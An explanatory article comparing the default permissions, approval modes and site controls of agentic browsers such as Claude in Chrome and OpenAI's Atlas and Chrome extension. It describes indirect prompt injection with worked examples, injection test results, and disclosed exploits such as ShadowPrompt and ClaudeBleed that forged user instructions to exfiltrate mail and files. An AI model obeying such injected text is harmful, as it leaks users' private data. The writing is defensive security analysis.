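# Default permissions in agentic browsers: connected accounts, site access and approval prompts compared

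## What an agentic browser may do before anyone changes a setting

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser with an extension, in which an AI model can open pages, click and type on the user's behalf. A typical task is to collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a shopping cart at a grocer's. Here, "agent" means the model together with the software that lets it act in the browser. Perplexity announced an agentic browser, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October, according to Vardanyan's *Building Browser Agents* (2025). Anthropic offers its model Claude as an extension for Google's Chrome, while Google, Microsoft, Brave and Mozilla have added assistants to existing browsers, and these vary widely in what they can do.

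What an agent may do at first depends on the browser's defaults, the settings in force before a user or administrator changes anything. Defaults differ considerably between products, and some differences matter more than they seem to if you don't know how an agent works.

### Reading a page and acting on it

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives the current page and chooses an action, the software performs it, and the model receives the result before choosing again.

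The model can inspect a screenshot of the page or receive the page as text. Every page has a document object model (DOM), a bulky tree of its headings, fields and buttons. Vardanyan, founder of the browser-agent company FillApp, gives the example of one form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes more than 100 lines of code. Browsers also keep a smaller accessibility tree for screen readers, in which the same field takes two entries, each with a reference number. To fill in the field, the model issues a command, in effect "type this text into element 39", and the software does the typing. The model can use similar commands to click, scroll, open an address, switch tabs or upload a file.

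Models working from screenshots often miss small targets such as the cells of a date picker, and page structure contains little information about applications like Google Sheets that draw their contents as an image. FillApp's agent therefore reads the accessibility tree and takes a screenshot when the tree lacks the information it needs.

The method also affects what the agent can read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. All of them read text the user would have had to scroll down to see. Claude's extension and Atlas in agent mode could also read a password the page displayed as dots.

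### The owner's authority

When someone signs in to a site, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it back with every later request. While the cookie is valid, the site treats that browser as the authenticated user, a state called a logged-in session. Agentic browsers are useful for errands that involve email, shopping or company systems because the agent can work in these existing sessions without needing a password.

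On a site where the user is logged in, the agent acts as the account owner. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) notes that an agent using a browser profile that keeps logins between sessions sends mail, posts and pays under the user's identity, and that many of those actions are irreversible. This creates the risk of a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that holds one party's authority and is tricked into using it for another. According to Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), if nothing isolates the agent, such a trick could reach any data or service that the user's browser can reach.

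### The same-origin policy, and how an agent gets around it

Browsers have long relied mainly on the same-origin policy to protect users who visit both a bank and a hostile site. *Same Origin Policy*, a document from the web standards body W3C, describes the aim as letting people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions at honest ones. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so the secure (https) and insecure (http) versions of a site count as two origins, as do versions of an address with and without "www".

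Suppose a user has a bank's page open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, and a script on the attacker's page asks the browser for the account balance. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, the browser labels the script and the balance with the origins of their respective pages and grants access only if the labels are equal. Here they differ, so the browser refuses, even if the attacker's page loads the bank's page in a frame. The browser does allow the user to copy the balance by hand and paste it into the other tab, because doing so authorises the transfer.

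An agent is software, but it reads and types like a user. Because it takes instructions in ordinary language, it is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in a page, email or document and the agent mistakes it for instructions. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team, calls this the primary new threat to all agentic browsers. The injected text can appear on a malicious site, in an advertisement's frame on a reputable one, or in a customer review.

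In the bank example, the user now asks an agent to pay the bill, and the account number enters the agent's interaction history, the running record of what it has been told and has seen. The user then asks the agent to post a comment on a forum, where a stranger has written that any assistant replying should include the account details it used most recently. If the agent obeys, it types the number into the comment box and submits it. The browser's check doesn't apply because no script has read across origins, so the browser handles the comment like any other form submission.

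Wang and colleagues point out that data can cross between origins without an attacker. If a page contains a frame from another origin and the user asks the agent to summarise everything visible into a text box on the outer page, the summary gives the frame's contents to the outer site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that when there is an attacker, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injected instructions. They note that stealing a bank's page from a frame works only if the bank permits framing and has lax cookie rules, which modern sites mostly avoid. The forum attack needs neither condition, because the agent visited the bank on the user's orders.

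### Five settings

An agent's attack surface is everything an attacker could use to make it read, change or send something it should not. Five settings determine most of this surface and can be used to compare products like for like.

1. Whether the agent is on. It may be active from the start, or wait until someone enables it. In a managed browser, one whose settings an organisation's administrator controls through policies, that someone may be the administrator.
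2. Which sites and tabs it can reach. The tab scope is the set of open tabs whose content the agent can read. An allowlist names sites the agent may use and a blocklist names sites it may never use, but "allowlist" has two meanings. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* an organisation's allowlist shuts out every other site, while an individual's list of approved sites merely stops the agent from asking each time.
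3. Which connected accounts it can use. A connector, which some vendors call an app, links the agent to an outside account such as email or file storage through an interface for software, with no web page involved. The user usually sets it up through OAuth consent, a step that lets one service act in an account at another within listed permissions called scopes.
4. When it asks. An approval prompt is a request that the user allow or refuse a site or an action before the agent goes on. Some products replace many of the prompts with automatic review, in which software, usually another model, allows or blocks each action without asking the user.
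5. What it can never do, whatever the user clicks. Anthropic's guide lists purchases, account creation and permanent deletion, among others.

The effect of each setting depends on the others. An agent that asks before every click but reads all open tabs has a different weakness from one that never asks but sees only one tab. Similarly, blocking a webmail site does not necessarily cut off a connector to the same mailbox.

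### When access is granted

A user can give an agent access at installation, on first run or during a task, and each requires a quite different decision.

Users are asked for the most permissions at installation, when they know least about what the agent will do. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists fifteen permissions that the extension requires, from reading page text to downloading files. Agents built into a browser by its vendor may skip this request. An update in late January 2026 let Gemini in Chrome type into pages, while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were still running their experiments.

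On first run, the user signs in to the vendor's account and makes choices that tend to persist. In the early-2026 version of Atlas, agent mode had access to personalised pages only after the user switched it to a "logged in" state, which then stayed on. Users often set up connectors at this stage too.

During a task, users decide about a particular site or action when they have the most context and probably the least patience. That decision can outlast the task. Anthropic's guide describes a choice between allowing one action and always allowing actions on the site. The second option remains in force until the user revokes it in the extension's settings, so after a few weeks of use the agent may have much wider access than its defaults allow.

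### What Chrome permits and what the extension permits itself

An extension can call only the browser functions that Chrome allows, and its own rules determine how it uses them.

The developer of a Chrome extension declares the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest. Google's *Declare permissions* distinguishes permissions that the user grants at installation, optional permissions that the extension can request later, and host permissions, which cover particular sites or all sites. Claude's extension relies mainly on the "debugger" permission, which Anthropic says lets Claude control the browser by clicking, typing and taking screenshots. Users can narrow an extension's access after installation, and Google's *Install and manage extensions* lists three levels: only when the user selects the extension, on the current site, or on all sites. These settings control host permissions,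 which the debugger function does not need, so it's doubtful how far they restrain an agent that acts through the debugger.

Approval prompts, permission modes and prohibited actions are part of the extension. Chrome has no rule against an extension clicking "Buy", so if Claude's extension declines to click it, Anthropic's software or model has made that decision. *Extension Permissions*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, says that the browser warns users about an update when the new version requires more permissions. An update that only makes the extension ask for approval less often requires no additional permissions, so Chrome should not warn users about it.

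Under Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy*, administrators can block extensions from up to 100 hosts or host patterns, which prevents script injection and cookie access there. They can also forbid specific permissions. Extensions that require a forbidden permission will not install, and those already installed will stop loading. Claude's extension requires the "debugger" permission, so forbidding that permission blocks the whole extension.

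### Limits in code and limits that depend on a model

Some limits hold whatever the model outputs. Vardanyan gives the example of a check that runs before each click and blocks any element whose label contains a word such as "refund" or "delete", unless the user has confirmed. Even if an injected instruction takes full control of the model, the click still fails. Other limits depend on a model judging that a request looks wrong. That model may be the agent's own, trained to ignore instructions in web pages, or a second one that reviews the first. These limits usually work, but a sufficiently clever text may defeat them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish what an agent cannot do from what it will not do, but admit that they could not always tell the two apart in their experiments, because a refusal looks the same from outside.

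Chrome's agent has two kinds of approval prompt. According to Parker, it checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and requires the user's confirmation before visiting them. Before a purchase or a message, it "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise because it depends on recognising that the next click will buy or send something.

Many designs combine strict enforcement by code with a model's judgement. Google plans for Chrome to withhold from the model any page outside a set of permitted origins. Code can enforce that limit strictly, but a model helps decide which origins are relevant enough to include. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) takes a similar approach within a page, attaching permission labels to its parts and then mechanically hiding content or disabling actions. Villa and Tan expect some labels to be wrong, so their system allows label changes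 only if they reduce privilege, which limits the damage.

Automatic review depends on a model even when it runs as a separate step. Vardanyan objects that a reviewing model that reads the same untrusted page is open to the same attack. Google addresses this by showing its reviewer only a description of the proposed action and none of the page's raw content. Anthropic says its reviewer can see the latest screenshot, which provides more information but also gives an attacker a way to put text in front of the reviewer.

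Code-enforced limits are not sufficient. A keyword rule misses a button labelled "Remove", and an allowlist that includes webmail also admits whatever strangers send to that mailbox. Code can guarantee that an approval prompt appears, but the prompt only helps if the user reads it, and Vardanyan reports that people who see too many approve out of habit. Still, the case for putting the important limits in code is strong. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that constrain a system's actions without relying on a model.

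Vendors' documentation rarely separates limits that ordinary software can enforce from limits that depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions, for example, includes both making purchases and following instructions found in emails or web pages. A program could block at least some purchases by recognising the address of a checkout page. No such rule can pick out an instruction hidden in ordinary prose, so the second prohibition has to rely on a model's judgement.

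## Claude in Chrome: from asking first to automatic review

Anthropic released its Chrome extension on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers on Max, one of its paid plans. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), permissions were the first line of defence. Users chose which sites Claude could use, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Users could also opt in to an experimental "autonomous mode" with far fewer prompts, though Claude kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, thought this was the most open-eyed approach he had seen. He still expected it to fail, because he doubted that end users could make good decisions about the risks.

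Over the next year Anthropic gave users fewer decisions to make. The *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* date the first step to 24 November 2025, when the extension opened to all Max subscribers and users could approve a plan once, then let Claude carry out the whole workflow within that plan. Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers got the extension on 18 December. By the spring of 2026 it had two modes, "Ask before acting" (the default) and "Act without asking".

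By about the start of August 2026, Anthropic had renamed both modes and added a third between them:

- **Manually approve**, formerly "Ask before acting". Claude waits for the user's approval, either of a plan or of each action.
- **Automatically approve**. A classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into safe and unsafe, reviews what Claude is about to do. Claude turns to the user only when something needs a decision.
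- **Skip all approvals**, formerly "Act without asking". Claude does not pause, and no automatic check reviews its actions.

### Which mode a user starts in

The default mode depends on which side panel the user has. Conversations in the classic panel are separate from the rest of the user's Claude account. The newer panel runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer, multi-step work, so its conversations appear in the user's saved history and can use the user's connectors. Engadget's *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar* reported its launch for Max and Team plans on 12 August 2026. By late August, Anthropic's documentation listed "Automatically approve" as the Cowork panel's default.

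| Plan | Side panel | Starting mode | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max and Team | Cowork | Automatically approve | Panel launched 12 August 2026 |
| Pro | Cowork | Automatically approve | Gradual rollout after 12 August 2026 |
| Ultra | Cowork | Automatically approve | In place by November 2026 |
| Enterprise, once an owner enables Cowork in the cloud | Cowork | Automatically approve | The day the owner enables it |
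| Enterprise otherwise, or any user who switches back | Classic | "Ask before acting" in July 2026; no default documented in November | Unclear |

The classic panel's default is unclear. The security company LayerX described "Ask before acting" as the default in May 2026, but Anthropic's November permissions guide gives a default only for the Cowork panel. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an undated announcement published after the release of Claude Opus 5 in July, describes automatic approval as the new norm, which users can switch off, and does not distinguish between the panels. Users of the classic panel can check their current setting in the drop-down menu.

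Users could easily have missed the change. Anthropic's *Release notes* run to 1 September 2026 and cover features as small as optional break reminders, but they have no entry for the new approval default. Chrome's own update warning would not have covered it either. The Cowork panel also keeps the last mode selected, so someone who picks "Skip all approvals" for one tedious job will still be in that mode the next time they open the panel.

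### One task in each panel

Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of a user who wants Claude to collect the amounts and dates from invoices on several vendors' portals and put them in a budget spreadsheet.

In the classic panel, with "Manually approve" on, Claude first writes a plan listing the websites it expects to use (here, the vendors' portals and the spreadsheet) and the approach it will take. The user can click "Make changes" and prompt again, or click "Approve plan". After approval, Claude works through the portals without asking at each one. It still stops before a sensitive step, such as downloading an invoice, and needs new permission for any site outside the plan.

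That last limit has failed at least once. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports a test in which the agent got approval for a plan and then, with no attacker involved, opened a domain that the plan did not include. Ordinary software that checked each address against the approved list should have prevented this, so the plan may work partly as an instruction to the model.

In the Cowork panel, the same mode does not include a plan. Claude may ask a question or two about what the user wants, then begins, requesting approval before each action. The user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny". A user who allows everything on the first vendor's portal should see few further prompts there, but will face the same choice at the second. Unlike in the classic panel, the user decides with the page in view but never sees the full list of sites in advance.

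"Automatically approve", the Cowork panel's default, removes most of those prompts. The classifier compares Claude's next action with the user's original request. Opening the second vendor's portal fits the request, but the classifier should block an attempt to email the invoices to a stranger. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and that after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step.

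Anthropic's descriptions of this review differ in scope. The permissions guide describes a review of every action, while the launch announcement for the Cowork panel describes a check before "anything consequential", such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file. For Team and Enterprise customers, Anthropic also lists a permission prompt before Claude acts on a new site, but doesn't say which mode it applies to. If that prompt also appears under automatic approval, the user in this example would still approve each portal once.

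The wording of the request matters more under automatic review than under manual approval. The classifier can compare actions more easily with a specific request, such as "Copy the amounts and dates from these four portals", than with "Sort out my invoices", which could cover paying them, disputing them or forwarding them to an accountant.

### Actions that need permission and actions Claude must refuse

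Some rules apply whichever mode the user has chosen. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists four kinds of action that always need the user's explicit permission:

- changing permission settings
- granting authorisations
- entering potentially sensitive information into a website
- permanently deleting things, such as emails or files, or emptying the trash

It prohibits eight more outright:

- making purchases or financial transactions
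- creating accounts
- handling sensitive credit card or identity data
- downloading files from untrusted sources
- giving investment or financial advice
- executing trades or investment transactions
- modifying system files
- completing instructions found in emails or web content

These lists change. Anthropic still prohibited permanent deletion in late August 2026, but by November Claude could do it with permission. During the 2025 pilot, Anthropic's example of a successful attack was an email that got Claude to delete a user's messages. Preventing that harm now depends on the approval prompt instead of an outright ban.

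Anthropic's pages also disagree with one another. The permissions guide prohibits purchases, but the launch announcement for the Cowork panel says Claude asks before making one, and the product page, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, says purchases and financial actions "wait for you". The guide requires permission for entering sensitive data, but Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists it as a prohibited action. The same page makes users responsible for any purchases Claude makes for them, which suggests that it can make some. The cautious assumption is that Claude can make a purchase once the user has agreed to it.

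When a user chooses "Always allow actions on this site", Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. However, the list of actions that need permission in every mode does not include downloading, so in "Skip all approvals" Claude might download a file without asking from any source it considers trusted.

Anthropic has also loosened its site restrictions. In the pilot, it blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude still cannot open known adult or piracy sites, but it now asks for permission before accessing financial ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably missed some sites in these categories.

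### What is left in Skip mode

Anthropic says that when Claude runs in "Skip all approvals" mode, "nothing checks its actions automatically". A few paragraphs later, it says the two lists above apply in every mode. Both statements can be true only if something other than an automatic check enforces the lists.

The extension may contain fixed rules that Anthropic does not count as checks, such as code that refuses to change the extension's own permission settings. Or Claude itself may enforce the lists, because Anthropic has trained or instructed it to stop at these actions. Claude seems to enforce most of the items, since deciding what counts as financial advice, an untrusted source or sensitive information takes judgement. During the pilot, Anthropic also used the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before the user's, to direct how Claude handled sensitive data and requests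 for sensitive actions.

Some outside evidence comes from LayerX, which tested version 1.0.69 of the extension in April 2026 and found that LayerX's own software could supply the confirmations Claude was asking the user for. This would have been much harder if the extension had required a click in its own panel. In the next version, Anthropic added approval prompts inside the panel, where other extensions cannot click, but these did not help users in "Act without asking" mode.

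So in Skip mode, most of the two lists is probably best read as describing how Claude normally behaves. The lists should work well when Claude misunderstands what the user wants. They offer much less protection against a successful injection, since the text that persuades Claude to share a file can also persuade it that the user has already agreed. Two other defences may still apply in Skip mode. The separate scan of incoming web content may continue, because Anthropic's statement concerns checks on actions, and site blocks should not depend on how often Claude asks.

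### Install permissions

Every mode uses the same install permissions. Besides "debugger", several expand what Claude can do without a person present. According to Anthropic, "tabs" lets Claude open, close and switch between tabs, "alarms" starts scheduled tasks at set times, and "downloads" lets it save and open files. "nativeMessaging" connects the extension to Anthropic's other software on the same computer. At least one permission, "webNavigation", is protective, because it lets Claude intervene when it detects that the user is on a high-risk site.

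The permissions cover more than the tabs Claude normally works in. The side panel can read the user's current tab without extra setup, and Claude can work across several tabs if the user drags them into its tab group. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and whatever they show becomes part of the conversation. The Cowork panel saves that conversation to the user's account, where the user can reopen it on other devices, so it may keep a lasting copy of a page that was open for only a minute.

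The Cloud Security Alliance is more concerned about the developer tools that come with the extension. One reads the browser's network requests, which can contain session identifiers and the tokens that give a service access to an account. Another runs scripts in the current page. Programmers find both useful, but most people who install the extension to fill in forms don't need them, and an attacker who gained control of Claude could use them.

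### What administrators start with

The extension is on by default on Team plans. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic described it in late August 2026 as off until an owner, the most senior kind of administrator, enabled it. By November it was on unless the organisation had already disabled it, so the default changed from off to on for Enterprise customers that had never changed the setting. Claude can act in an employee's browser only after the employee installs the extension or the organisation deploys it.

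The extension is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If an owner turns it on, Anthropic says, Claude still cannot open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the default site policy. Even then, Anthropic's agreement with the customer on handling protected health data does not cover the extension. This is Anthropic's strictest default, and the only one of these defaults in which the agent starts without access to any site.

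Other organisations have to draw up their own allowlist and blocklist. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist, which implies that customers do not get one automatically. The lists also apply to a second browser, built into the Claude desktop app. That browser has its own switch, so it stays on if an owner turns off only the extension. It starts without the user's existing logins, but Anthropic lets users import cookies from their other browsers. This option is on by default for Team and Enterprise customers outside the HIPAA configuration.

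A third switch lets Cowork sessions run in the cloud, but it also affects how often Claude asks for approval, which an owner might overlook. When an Enterprise owner turns it on, employees who already use the extension get the Cowork panel without reinstalling anything, and that panel starts in "Automatically approve". Anthropic's page for administrators describes site lists, role-based permissions and a policy that ties the extension to one organisation's account, but no control that would keep everyone in "Manually approve".

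Anthropic does not support zero data retention for Claude in Chrome. Under that arrangement, a vendor keeps no copy of a customer's data, so the lack of support is also a constraint for organisations with strict rules on storing data.

### Injection results, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic justifies asking less often by pointing to tests of indirect prompt injection. The first results, from the August 2025 pilot, covered 123 test cases in 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic's new defences cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% with no mitigations to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as malicious form fields invisible to people, the defences cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all of these tests in autonomous mode, with no user there to refuse an action.

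In November 2025, Anthropic reported results against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. No attack in the company's original evaluation succeeded against the newer models Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore retired that evaluation and assembled a harder set of attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to break a system.

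| Test | Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Not named | None | 23.6% |
| Pilot, August 2025 | Not named | New mitigations | 11.2% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 | Content probes and action classifier | 0% |
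| Harder test, 2026 | Fable 5 | Content probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The 2026 percentages count only attacks that reached the model, because Claude sometimes never opens the page containing the malicious text. The probes scan incoming web content and warn Claude about likely injections. The action classifier is the same one used for automatic approval. The few successful attacks on Fable 5 all occurred in scenarios that Anthropic rated low in severity.

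This is a large improvement, and other results support it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Still, these numbers depend on the attacks used in the test. Without extra safeguards, Opus 5 scored 0% on the old evaluation and 3.8% on the new one because the attacks improved. The best safeguards of November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5 against attacks collected later. A zero in the table means that this collection of attacks failed. Anthropic does not give the size of the collection, so it's hard to say how far below 0.3% the true rate might be.

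The best results also apply to only one mode, because they include the action classifier, which does not run in Skip mode. For someone using Opus 5 in Skip mode, the nearest published figure is 3.8%, though the actual rate may be somewhat lower if the content probes still run. Claude in Chrome works with all of Anthropic's public models, but these results do not cover Fable 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026.

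### Which senders the extension trusted

Those tests all concern malicious text in content that Claude reads. In 2026, security researchers disclosed that attackers could also give Claude instructions that appeared to come from the user. The extension accepts certain messages from Anthropic's site, claude.ai, for example to run a demonstration for new users. Researchers repeatedly found that it could not identify who on that site was sending them.

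An attacker could exploit the first flaw, ShadowPrompt, just by getting a user to visit a malicious web page. Koi Security found that the extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, including one that hosted another company's flawed CAPTCHA software. This trust and the CAPTCHA flaw together let any website send Claude a request as though the user had typed it. An attacker could have read files in Google Drive, sent email in the user's name or stolen a token for continuing access to the account. Koi Security reported the problem on 26 December 2025. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic restricted the extension's trust to the exact origin https://claude.ai, and Koi Security advises users to run version 1.0.41 or later. The CAPTCHA vendor fixed its software in February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the disclosure in March.

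Trusting one exact origin still left a gap, because other Chrome extensions can run scripts inside a page, and those scripts carry the page's origin. ClaudeBleed, which LayerX reported on 27 April 2026, exploited this gap. It worked only if the user had installed a second, malicious extension that could run a script on claude.ai, but the extension needed no special permissions to do so. LayerX used the flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email and copy code from a private repository.

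Anthropic replied that it already knew of the issue, and on 6 May it released version 1.0.70 with additional approval prompts. LayerX considers this a partial fix. The prompts did not protect users in "Act without asking" mode, and LayerX found a way to open a session that behaved as if it were in that mode even when the user had chosen to be asked. In May, Anthropic also limited outside callers to a fixed set of tasks.

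That restriction only partly fixed the problem. Manifold Security reported two more flaws on 21 May, and according to TechRadar both were still unpatched in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. One let any extension with access to claude.ai start any of nine predefined tasks by faking a user's click. According to The Hacker News (2026), these included tasks involving the user's Gmail, calendar and most recent Google Doc. In "Ask before acting", the default mode at the time, a forged task still required the user to click an approval box.

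Most users no longer see that box by default. Automatic review is a poor substitute here because the classifier compares Claude's actions with the user's request, and in these attacks the request is forged. If the forged request is to summarize the inbox, reading the inbox matches it. The classifier also looks for signs of data theft and might stop a later step. But if Manifold's findings still apply to the current version, the August change of default has made them more serious.

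An organisation's administrators can use Chrome's host-blocking policy to keep every other extension off claude.ai. This removes the precondition for ClaudeBleed and the forged clicks, and it does not depend on Anthropic. People who manage their own browsers can get much the same protection by using Claude in a separate Chrome profile with no other extensions installed.

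## OpenAI: the Atlas browser and its successors in ChatGPT

Unlike Anthropic, which added its agent to a browser people already had, OpenAI first built a new browser, Atlas, and closed it less than a year later. OpenAI's agent now works in the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser, which keeps its own logins, and through a Chrome extension, which uses the user's existing Chrome logins. The choice between the two largely determines which accounts the agent can act in.

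### What Atlas allowed

Atlas launched for Macs on 21 October 2025. On first run, users signed in to ChatGPT and could import data from another browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history as importable, but not cookies. Atlas therefore probably started without any logged-in sessions, though users could easily log in with their imported passwords.

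ChatGPT could then read the pages the user visited, except on sites where the user had switched off "page visibility". Atlas could also keep browser memories, which were details from visited sites that ChatGPT used in later answers. At launch, OpenAI said users could turn these on. By June 2026, browser memories were on by default for new users, according to OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas*.

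At launch, OpenAI offered agent mode in Atlas as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, while free users got the browser without it. Users started agent mode from a menu or by accepting ChatGPT's offer to start clicking. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access the computer's files and other applications. On certain sensitive sites, such as banks, it paused to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI describes this check as requiring the user to be present, but not to approve each step.

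Users could run the agent with or without their logins. In logged-out mode, it ignored existing cookies and could not enter any of the user's accounts without specific approval. It's less clear which mode was the default. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* presents logged-out mode as the alternative, but the early-2026 version that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested started logged out. Their account is probably the better guide to that version because they tested the software itself. Once a user switched the logins on, they stayed available for later tasks, which matters for attacks that carry data from one origin to another. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack on Atlas.

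### Atlas at work, and its closure

OpenAI made Atlas available to every workspace on its Business plan without asking an administrator to opt in. Atlas was off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and employees could not sign in with their work accounts until an owner enabled it. In July 2026 Atlas was still in beta on both plans, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* advised customers not to use it with regulated, confidential or production data.

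That advice fits poorly with the Business default, which let an employee at a small firm install Atlas, import work passwords and start agent mode before anyone responsible for security knew. Administrators who did know still had few controls. OpenAI provided no allowlist or blocklist for Atlas, did not include its activity in the audit logs organisations can collect from ChatGPT, and left it outside OpenAI's SOC 2 security attestation. Firms could use device-management software to control extensions, some cookie rules and the password manager. Enterprise administrators could disable agent mode, but only by disabling it in ChatGPT too.

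OpenAI announced Atlas's closure on 9 July 2026, alongside its GPT-5.6 model and an improved browser in the desktop app, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called it a reshuffle more than a retreat from browsing. Users had until 9 August to export their bookmarks. They could not import active sessions into another browser, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

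Organisations that used Atlas may still have browser data to delete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users not to assume that uninstalling the browser deletes its cookies or memories.

### The built-in browser

The desktop app's browser began as a tool for programmers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In May 2026, OpenAI's *In-app browser* recommended it for previewing web applications and opening public pages. The browser did not support cookies, extensions or signing in, so an attacker who took control of the agent in it would have found no web accounts to use.

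By July, users could sign in to sites, save passwords, install extensions and download files in the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser. The browser still keeps its state separate from Chrome's, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains. If someone has logged in to their bank in Chrome but never in the desktop app, the agent cannot use that session from the built-in browser.

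This separation tends to weaken over time because each login adds an account that the agent can use later, until the site ends the session or the user clears it in the settings. By November 2026, users could also import cookies, passwords and history from another browser, unless an administrator prevented it. Importing cookies could transfer many sessions at once, so in this respect the built-in browser can start with more access than Atlas did.

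The agent cannot use the built-in browser until the user installs the Browser plugin. After that, ChatGPT asks before using each new website, unless the user has already allowed the host or chosen a more permissive setting. It may also ask before saving a download. When a task needs an account that is already open in Chrome, ChatGPT may suggest the Chrome extension instead. This saves the user a login, but it moves the task from a browser signed in to a few of the user's accounts to one that may be signed in to nearly all of them.

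### The Chrome extension

OpenAI released the extension for Codex on 7 May 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows* reported that it could work across several tabs in the background, keeping each task's tabs in their own group. By August, users could open a chat beside the current page, and TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* describes using it to organise shopping spread over several tabs. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can also act from this side chat, for example by changing a dashboard's filters or filling out a form.

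The extension does nothing until the user adds the Chrome plugin in the desktop app, installs the extension and accepts Chrome's permission request. By default, the agent then asks before it interacts with each new website. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, in its June 2026 version, lists three possible answers:

- allow the website for the current chat
- always allow the host, so that the agent can return without asking
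- decline

Site approval applies to a host, such as example.com, and covers whatever the agent does there. A user who allows a webmail host so that the agent can find one receipt has also allowed it to search years of other messages. ChatGPT should ask again before sending a message, because OpenAI requires a separate confirmation for sensitive actions.

Users can edit an allowlist and a blocklist in the app's settings. If they remove a site from either list, the agent goes back to asking about it. They can also turn on "Always allow browser content", which stops the agent from asking about any website. OpenAI marks this switch "Elevated Risk".

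Browsing history carries the same label. It can include search terms, internal company addresses and activity from the user's other signed-in devices, so a request made on a work laptop could bring in pages the user opened on a phone. Once relevant entries are in the agent's context, a malicious page might trick the agent into copying them elsewhere. In June, the agent therefore asked for permission each time before using history, limited its access to that request, and offered no "always allow" option.

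### Why the allowlist does not confine the agent

One of OpenAI's examples for the extension is updating a Salesforce account from call notes. A sales representative who does this every day might choose to always allow Salesforce. If the agent then finds that the customer's address is missing, it might try to look for it on the customer's website, which is not on the allowlist.

When the agent needs a site outside the allowlist to find the address, ChatGPT asks whether it may use that site. The representative can allow it with one click, so the allowlist doesn't confine the agent to the listed sites. With "Always allow browser content" on, the agent would go to the new site without asking, and the allowlist would have no effect.

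The personal allowlist only lists the sites where the user no longer wants prompts. The blocklist keeps the agent away from particular sites, but the user has to think of them in advance. OpenAI's June documentation describes no way for individual users to block everything except a few chosen sites. An organisation's administrator can, for example, set default site access to "Block" and add a rule that allows Salesforce, and employees cannot override that with an approval.

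A longer allowlist also makes the website prompt less useful against an attacker. Suppose the representative has also set Gmail to be always allowed, and a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to reply with the customer's phone numbers. The agent could copy the numbers from Salesforce into a Gmail reply without triggering a website prompt, because it has not visited a new host. The remaining defences are the model's resistance to the hidden instructions, any automatic review, and the confirmation the agent should request before sending a message.

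The blocklist does not cover connectors either. The agent can switch between Chrome and plugins as a task requires, and a connected Gmail app has its own permission levels.

### Broad permissions from Chrome, narrower ones from OpenAI

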